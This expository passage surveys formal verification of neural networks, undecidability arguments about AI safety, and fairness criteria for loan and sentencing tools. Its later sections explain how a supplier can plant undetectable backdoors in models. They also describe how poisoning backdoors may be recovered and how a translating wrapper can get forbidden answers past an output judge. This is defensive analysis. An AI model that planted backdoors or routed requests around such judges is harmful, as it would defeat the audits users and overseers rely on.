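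Training a neural network to be easy to verify makes it less accurate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. One of them sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 83.5% of the test images right. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its full range would not make the answer wrong. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A network trained in the ordinary way on the same photographs gets more than 95% right.

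A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified share was only 60.3%. The verifier did not finish 14% of its checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

### What the best tools can settle

The competition's organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. For each case, a tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. The table gives its results on six of the 2025 benchmarks, as Kaulen and colleagues report them.

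| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
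| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every case for the network with 138 million parameters but failed on 75 cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some cases for the large network allowed changes to only a single pixel, which left few inputs to check. For the transformers, the designers deliberately made the set difficult by removing cases that a simple method could prove or where an attack had found a counterexample.

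Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also hard to verify because their attention step multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* times *x* lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic, which treats the two factors as unrelated, gives the wider range of −1 to 1. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard operation with another to make verification easier. These networks classified about 60% of test images correctly.

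Most of the image properties are local, meaning that each covers small changes to one chosen picture, so a proof for one picture implies nothing about another. Verifiers can prove properties over a network's entire operating range when the network has few inputs. One benchmark contains safety checks for control systems with two to six inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's cases, proving six and refuting six.

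### The gap in scale

The largest network in the 2026 competition again had 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. Kimi K2 is a transformer, so the small vision transformers are a closer comparison, and it has about 13 million times as many parameters as the largest of them. Developers of the leading closed models generally keep the models' sizes secret.

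The number of possible inputs widens the gap further. If a model reads prompts of 1,000 words or word fragments, with 100,000 possibilities for each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts. A guarantee against misuse has to cover every prompt an adversary could send, not just small changes to one prompt. *Science of Safe AI* calls formal bounds on network behaviour an attractive defence but says strong bounds for large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

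Faster verifiers would not supply a specification either. According to the same report, properties concerning meaning usually have no formula. The sentence classifier in the table shows one way around this. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one of people asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical questions. They generated rewordings of each sentence, and a separate language model turned every version into a list of numbers. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists.

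For about 60% of the boxes, the verifier found a point where the network gave the wrong answer, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and someone who wants to get a dangerous request past a classifier would look for such a rewording. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

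One benchmark tests whether a digit classifier can handle slanted handwriting, a more natural variation than arbitrary changes to pixels. A second network generates slanted versions of an image and feeds them to the classifier, and the two networks are verified together. In 2025, three tools settled all 72 cases. A proof covers every slant the second network can generate, but its relevance to real handwriting depends on whether those include the slants people actually write.

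Networks that make decisions about loans or job applications are often much closer to what verifiers can handle. A small network that reads a few dozen numbers about each applicant is within the sizes in the table. Until recently, the competition's standard format could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network, such as runs on the same applicant with two different recorded ethnicities. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, introduced in 2026, can do so. Researchers had already built specialised fairness verifiers, but general tools can now accept such rules directly. An employer that uses a large language model to read CVs cannot verify it this way, because the network is far too big.

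### Whether to believe the verifier

A proof that a network is safe is only useful if the verifier is sound, and verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property fails, anyone can catch the error by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but if it wrongly reports that the property holds, the error may go unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that violates the property.

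α,β-CROWN's developers built a test for this in 2025. They hid a counterexample in each of 50 cases, so any claim of proof probably means that the verifier has a bug. The results list 12 of the cases as proved by NeuralSAT, the runner-up that year, and 18 as proved by CORA, which came fourth. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

Competition results can also mix proofs with weaker, probabilistic guarantees. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases for the classifiers with 100 classes, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences, counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's reported proofs. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

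Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different machines may round differently. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 they standardised the software used to check counterexamples, which makes the verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't determine whether a borderline input would break the property on another machine.

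One remedy for bugs in verifiers is to have them produce proofs that a small program can check, as in proof-carrying code. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, but it is not yet required. Such proofs may matter more as AI systems write verifiers. For example, a team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in 2026.

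### Certifying a network by adding noise

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It does not require analysing the network's insides. Its best-known guarantee comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *p*A be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*B an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. The combined system then gives the same answer for every changed input within a distance *R* of the original:

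*R* = (*s*/2) × ( *F*(*p*A) − *F*(*p*B) )

*F* is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so *F*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the input.

The formula holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A move of length *d* can lower *F*(*p*A) and raise *F*(*p*B) by at most *d*/*s* each. The second answer therefore stays less likely than the first as long as 2*d*/*s* is less than *F*(*p*A) − *F*(*p*B). Setting these equal and solving for *d* gives *R*.

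If *s* is 0.5, colour values run from 0 to 1, the top answer has a probability of at least 90% and no other answer has more than 10%, then *F*(0.9) is about 1.28, *F*(0.1) is about −1.28, and *R* is about 0.64. The guarantee then covers a change of up to 0.64 to a single colour value. But if an adversary spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard photograph, the guarantee covers a change to each value of less than half a step on a 255-step brightness scale.

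The verifier has to estimate *p*A and *p*B by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of error. The verifier draws the noise itself, and an adversary who picks the input cannot control it, so this test, unlike an ordinary one, does not depend on a fair sample of future users. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even complete agreement among the copies certifies a distance of only about 3.8 times *s*. More noise extends this distance but makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for changes of length up to 0.5.

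The method only requires running the network, so it works for networks far too large for branch-and-bound. However, each certificate requires thousands of runs, and it covers the network combined with the noise rather than the network alone.

It also certifies only against small numerical changes, and the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. A sticker on a road sign may change many pixels by large amounts but leave the sign's meaning intact. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes robustness research in general for often studying small bounded changes when cameras have to cope with rain and fog. In language, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete paraphrase leaves its meaning unchanged. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by deleting or replacing words, including for prompt filters, but an adversary can rewrite the whole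 request. Changing the name on a CV to suggest a different ethnicity may also be a large change in the network's numbers, even though it should make no difference to the decision.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers do not use information about what a network has learned. Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use such information in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what procedure it follows. The researchers trained small single-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list.

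There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. Running the network on every list and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for a language model. Gross and colleagues found that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can therefore check how much more weight the attention step gives to larger numbers, and how reliably the copying step works, without running the network on every list.

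They wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of its workings gave a tighter lower bound on its accuracy. This makes proof length a useful test of whether researchers understand a network. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy over all lists, so it gives little protection against an adversary.

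Two later papers from 2024, both co-authored by Gross, extended the approach to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and found a compact description of a ReLU layer, which had been hard to summarise. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. They proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate. The others may be just as accurate, but their explanation of the networks was not good enough to prove it.

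Gross and colleagues identify the unexplained part of each network as the main difficulty. The network's parameters deviate from the tidy procedure in many small ways, with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume that these deviations combine in the worst possible way. In the worst case, 1,000 deviations of 0.01 each add up to 10, which could swamp the output. If their signs are random and independent, the total will typically be about 0.3.

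*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes reasoning about quantities by assuming they are unrelated until someone finds a connection. This could produce useful estimates for networks too large for proofs. But the estimates can be wrong when deviations happen to add up instead of cancelling out, and an adversary who can choose the input has a reason to look for inputs that make this happen.

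## Theorems on what no verifier can decide

An exact check of a neural network will eventually finish, though it may take impractically long. But mathematicians have proved that for most questions about what computer programs do, no procedure gives the right answer for every program, however long it runs. Some researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system. Whether they are right depends on what each theorem assumes.

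### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program *H* can do this correctly in every case. If *H* existed, a programmer could write a program *P* that runs *H* on *P*'s own code. *P* would then run forever if *H* predicted that it would stop, and stop otherwise, so *H* would be wrong about *P*.

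In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Two examples are "never outputs another customer's account number" and "never changes a loan decision because of the applicant's recorded ethnicity".

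The proof turns any perfect verifier into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs another customer's account number. Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and write a new chatbot that ignores what the customer types and does two things:

1. It runs *M* on *w* without showing the result.
2. If *M* stops, it prints another customer's account number.

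This chatbot leaks exactly when *M* stops on *w*. The verifier could therefore determine, for every *M* and *w*, whether *M* stops on *w*, which Turing proved impossible. Similar constructions work for the other non-trivial semantic properties.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not make any particular program impossible to verify. For example, reading the code of a chatbot that answers every message with "Please call your branch" is enough to prove that it never leaks an account number.

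No verifier can always finish, certify every safe program, and never certify an unsafe one, but a verifier can do any two of these. Designers of guaranteed safe AI already give up certifying everything safe, since their verifiers block some harmless actions. The compiler for the Rust language makes the same compromise. It rejects some programs that would never misuse memory because it cannot establish that they are safe, and programmers rewrite them.

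For any given set of rules, some leak-free programs cannot be proved leak-free. If a program leaks, a computer that tries all its inputs in parallel will eventually find the leak. If every leak-free program had a proof, the computer could search for leaks and proofs side by side, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would decide whether any program leaks, contrary to Rice's theorem. A developer who wrote a leak-free program without a proof would have to change the program or add axioms to get one.

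The theorem mostly does not apply to neural networks, because a single run always takes a fixed number of steps. In the peer-reviewed article *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that if the input has *L* bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. They also explain that developers lose this advantage when they run a language model in a loop, as an agent that keeps working until it produces a stop signal, because nothing ensures that the loop ends.

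The halting problem applies to any agent that can write and run any code with no limit on time or memory, so no procedure can predict, for every task it might be given, whether the agent will finish. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), an article in *PNAS Nexus*, uses the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. This is true of some aspects of such a system's behaviour, but others are easy to predict. If an agent can reach a bank's payment system only through a program that refuses transfers above £100, it cannot send a larger transfer, whatever it computes.

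Melo and colleagues recommend forcing every system to stop after a set number of steps, which makes questions about its behaviour decidable again. They acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that the system may turn out to be unsafe. They suggest about 2⁸⁰ possibilities as a tractable scale, as opposed to 2 to the power of a million. A computer that checked a billion possibilities per second would still need 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰, so a verifier would need proofs that cover many cases at once.

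### Systems that never make a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint, apply Turing's self-referential trick to AI. They define three terms:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It answers each problem correctly or abstains.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

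Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, the system *A* always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. Its task is to determine whether a program stops. They construct a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* stops, *G* loops forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

If *A* answered that *G* stops, the answer would be false, so a safe *A* never gives it, and *G* therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can prove this in a few lines, but *A* itself can only abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to systems that behave randomly, to planning, and to searching for paths through a network.

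The argument still holds for real computers, which are finite. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people can prove will not stop within *T* steps, using a short proof that assumes *A* is safe. *A* has to abstain on this program unless it runs for almost *T* steps itself. If *T* is a trillion, the proof is a few lines long, but *A* needs nearly a trillion steps to answer.

The conclusion sounds alarming mainly because of how "safe" and "AGI" are defined. "Safe" here concerns truth and has little to do with harm. A chatbot that gives a poisoner accurate instructions makes no false claim, and a screening program can be biased without claiming anything. The definition of "AGI" is so demanding that it excludes a system that solves every human-solvable problem except *G*.

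People also have an advantage because *A* is "trusted", which lets them reason from the assumption that it is safe. If *A* used the same reasoning to answer that *G* stops, it would make its own answer false. A second AI system that trusts *A* could solve *G* as easily as a person can, but someone could then write a new *G* aimed at the second system, as Panigrahy and Sharan observe about upgraded versions of *A*. The same trick works on people, since everyone except Jane can truthfully assert the sentence "Jane will never truthfully assert this sentence". Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and that practical systems may rely on looser notions of safety and trust.

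Accepting a probability instead of certainty still leaves some programs undecided. In a weaker version of safety, if *A* answers "halts" with some probability, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, for any *A* that meets this condition and always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which *A* always abstains.

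A sound verifier is safe in their sense, so the theorem implies that every such verifier will fail to certify some program that people who trust the verifier can see is fine. This matters little for a bank, since its payment software doesn't need to resemble *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as these systems become more general. But an adversary who submitted *G* to a sound verifier would only get it blocked.

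### An argument from complexity

Two arguments from 2026 have broader conclusions, but neither proof fully supports its conclusion. Each argument appears in a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

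Hasan encodes each interaction with an AI system as one string that contains the input, the output and the policy the output should obey. The argument assumes that, for infinitely many lengths *m*, at least 2^(*m* − *d*) of the 2^*m* possible strings comply, where *d* is a constant. There are too few short programs to print all the compliant strings, so some compliant interactions have very high complexity.

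The theorem is that, for any sound set of proof rules and any large enough *n*, no proof can show that a particular string both complies and has a complexity above *n*. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all possible proofs and print the first string proven to comply and to have a complexity above one million. If the search instructions took 10,000 bits, the whole program would be only slightly longer, because writing down the number one million takes about 20 bits. The program would therefore print a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

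Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The conclusion does not follow, because a verifier can prove that an interaction complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy requires only that the output begin with a 1. Half of all outputs comply, so the assumption holds, and a verifier can certify every compliant output by reading its first bit. A verifier can also certify every compliant interaction under any policy that a program can check one interaction at a time, since the record of the check is a proof of compliance.

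As a remedy, Hasan proposes that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This design is sensible but fits badly with the conclusion. If some compliant outputs had no proof under the verifier's rules, the systems would have nothing to attach to them.

### An argument from change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safety certificate can remain valid when a system rewrites itself. In the paper, an update is a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

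Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status under the update is itself a non-trivial semantic property.

Gumbau Mezquita then makes the stronger claim that no procedure can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if people know that the present one is. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the preprint's own example contradicts the claim. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. The successor is always unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "safety will be lost" is right about every safe program. The difficulty in this example is determining whether the present version is safe.

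The stronger conclusion holds for some other updates. Suppose an update makes a program freeze on every input for which it used to output 0. No procedure can always determine whether a program ever outputs 0, even among programs that give an output for every input, so no procedure can always predict whether this update is safe. Developers who let a system rewrite itself without restriction should therefore not expect a tool that always distinguishes harmless changes from dangerous ones.

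Developers can restrict the changes instead. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if they allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, but counts this as a loss of generality. The loss may be small. A bank could replace its chatbot every week and keep a verified filter that removes other customers' account numbers from every reply. The filter's certificate would remain valid through each replacement. For changes that no such filter covers, the bank can keep the old version running until the new one has a certificate.

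Gumbau Mezquita also rejects Melo and colleagues' proposal to avoid undecidability by considering only finite machines. A verifier can in principle check any one finite machine, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure. This matters only if one certificate must cover all possible machines, and the bank needs a certificate only for the machine it runs.

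A further claim is that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, since any supervisor able to check a general AI would also be a general AI that needs checking. The claim is weaker when the AI has to supply a proof, as with proof-carrying code, since the supervisor can then be a simple proof checker. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This limitation would make the system less useful without making it less safe.

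### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Ordinary developers have no reason to write a program like *G*, but a dishonest supplier may have good reason to build a model that defeats verification. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm hides a backdoor in the model that lets it get any application approved by altering the application very slightly. It can then sell this service to applicants. Here the supplier misuses the system, and the bank may be honest and careful.

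Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results, for different levels of access to the model. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, then for any model, no efficient test can find even one application that the tampered model and the original treat differently. If the bank can inspect the entire model and its training data, their proof that detection is infeasible covers only certain simple training methods, which are far from those behind modern language models. Both results assume that some mathematical problems used in cryptography have no efficient solution. Unlike Rice's theorem, they don't rule out finding the backdoor by exhaustive search, but the search would take far too long.

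The theorem also implies that, for the training methods in question, an efficient and sound verifier must refuse to certify nearly every honest model. A sound verifier never certifies that a tampered model resists small changes to its input. If an efficient one often certified honest models, its verdicts would distinguish them from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. A supplier might get around this limit by providing a proof along with the model, because the theorem covers only tests that start from the model and its training data.

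Such a backdoor defeats audits for bias, among other tests. The tampered model would get practically the same result as an untampered one, even though the firm could use the backdoor to decide who gets a loan.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider defences that don't depend on detection. The bank could demand proof that the firm carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. This works well when the firm supplies only computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the bank also relies on the firm to choose the procedure. The bank could add random noise to each application, as in randomized smoothing, but it would have to know how large the secret alterations can be. Further training by the bank may not help, since some of these backdoors survive it.

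An outsider who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data has less power than a supplier. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of such examples, a defender can learn it in the same way the model did. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some that trigger the backdoor and some that don't. Kaneko assumes the defender already has these examples, which may be hard to get in practice. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. The proof does not cover a supplier who controls the training process or edits the model directly.

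### Designing systems that can be verified

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because developers can design their systems to be verifiable. Melo and colleagues agree and describe one method, in which developers start with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, and the construction of each system proves that it has the property.

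This works well for some rules against bias. If no part of a screening program reads an applicant's recorded ethnicity, no combination of the parts can react to it. But equal pass rates can disappear when parts are combined. Suppose each of a program's two stages passes half of the applicants from each of two groups. If the same people pass both stages in the first group, half of that group gets through. If the stages are independent in the second group, only a quarter does. Misuse poses a similar problem, since two harmless answers may be dangerous together.

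Melo and colleagues also propose putting a judge between the model and the user. The judge is a program that approves or rejects each output, and the user gets a harmless stock reply in place of a rejected one. As with the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, nobody then has to analyse the model, provided that the model and the judge always finish running. The judge can be a simple text comparison if it only has to catch account numbers written as digits, but to catch help with a weapon it would have to recognise dangerous content in any form. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A separate impossibility theorem applies to filters on prompts.

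An adversary can use the same technique. Melo and colleagues note that someone can wrap a safe model in a program that translates a forbidden request into an acceptable one, lets the model answer, and translates the answer back. The judge's guarantee still holds, because every output it checked was acceptable, but the person using the program has the forbidden answer.

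## Turning "unbiased" into a property that can be proved

The easiest rule against bias to verify is that no part of a program may read an applicant's recorded ethnicity. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers it ineffective because a program can often predict a person's group from other information, such as a postcode.

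The rule can even make a system less fair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers cause more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one ethnic group also tend to buy red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges this group. If it also considers ethnicity, it can allow for the fact that a red car is weaker evidence of aggressive driving among the group's members. In the paper's simple linear model, this makes the prices fair, yet a verifier for unawareness would reject them and certify the prices based on colour alone.

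### Five candidate specifications

Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to applicants it rates as high-risk. Let *A* be an applicant's group, either *a* or *b*. Let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if she would repay, and let *Ŷ* be 1 if the program refuses her. Some programs also produce a score *S*, an estimate of the probability of default. The vertical bar means "given that". A specification against bias could require any of the following:

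- Demographic parity: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*). The bank refuses the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. Among people who would repay, the bank refuses the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.
- Calibration within groups: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A*) = *s*, for every score and both groups. Of the people in either group with a score of 20%, 20% default.
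- Individual fairness: *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x*′)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′), for every two applicants *x* and *x*′. Here *d* measures how much the applicants differ in ways that matter for a loan, *M* gives the probabilities of each decision, and *D* is the distance between those probabilities.
- Counterfactual fairness: P(*Ŷ*(*A*←*a*) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A*←*b*) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*). *X* is everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and *Ŷ*(*A*←*b*) is the decision she would have received had she belonged to group *b*.

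Demographic parity is simple but allows obvious injustice. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it refused the same share of each. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one group. When default rates differ between groups, demographic parity also rules out a program that predicts every default correctly. Equalized odds always permits such a program, and Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust an existing program's decisions to satisfy it. The adjustment may require a different threshold for each group, in which case the program needs data on each applicant's group.

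*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, the rule that similar people should be treated similarly. Under one common way of comparing outcomes, if two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of refusal can differ by at most five percentage points. The rule can hold for every conceivable pair of applicants, so it suits a proof for all inputs. But what the rule requires depends on how the difference between applicants is measured. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to rate the similarity of a small sample of pairs, and notes that no such sample can guarantee the rule for all pairs.

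Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, which describes which facts about a person influence which others. The verifier infers the applicant's hidden traits from what the bank knows, changes her group, and recalculates everything her group affects, including the decision. In the insurance example, this may change the colour of the driver's car as well as the ethnicity on her form. A program that uses only facts unaffected by group is always counterfactually fair.

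If a person's group is also independent of the hidden traits, averaging the formula over all applicants yields demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are closely related. Counterfactual fairness therefore also rules out some accurate predictors.

### The identity behind the COMPAS dispute

Several of these criteria came into conflict over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were correct and the conflict was unavoidable.

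Her result relates four quantities, given here for the bank:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who would repay that the bank refuses.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who would default that the bank accepts.

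For any group, these quantities satisfy

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting applicants. In a group of *N* applicants, the bank correctly refuses *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number it wrongly refuses, and dividing that number by the *N* × (1 − *p*) applicants who would repay gives the false-positive rate.

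Suppose the positive predictive value is 80% and the false negative rate is 30% in both groups, but half of group *a* would default and only a fifth of group *b* would.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly refused | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly refused | 175 | 70 |
| Would repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

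A reliable applicant from group *a* is four times as likely to be refused as a reliable applicant from group *b*. The bank could lower group *a*'s false-positive rate to 4.4% and keep the PPV at 80%, but only by accepting 82.5% of the group's defaulters. If it instead gave group *b* the same error rates as group *a*, refusals would be correct 80% of the time in group *a* but only 50% in group *b*.

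Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Because of this gap, no adjustment to COMPAS could have exactly met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness.

### Why no score meets all the conditions

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar theorem for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would default.

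Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would default. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

With the base rates in the table, *x* must equal 1 − *y* for group *a* and (1 − *y*)/4 for group *b*. Both can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means every defaulter scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

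The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, the bank could satisfy them by giving everyone the same score, though this would not help it distinguish between applicants. Chouldechova's identity allows another exception because it concerns only yes-or-no decisions. A program that never refused a reliable applicant would have a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, and could miss the same share of defaulters in each. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the program with a committee of loan officers would not help.

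*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that if base rates differ between groups, only a perfect or uninformative score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, as defined for scores. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a program is fair. Each criterion in its framework compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, some quantity outside the checklist will have different averages, even if the averages match for every quantity on it.

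This second theorem shows that a certificate covers only the criteria on its list, and a verifier can only check a list that someone has written. It doesn't establish that every checklist leaves a real injustice undetected, because it treats every statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, including ones nobody would call unjust, such as one group living further north.

### Tolerances and uses

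One reply to these theorems is to allow small differences between groups. With COMPAS's base rates, a program could have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, and its PPVs would be 78% and 69%, which would satisfy a specification that allowed differences of ten percentage points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same error rates would give PPVs of about 78% and 47%, which would exceed that limit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes the conflict as easing smoothly as the tolerance grows.

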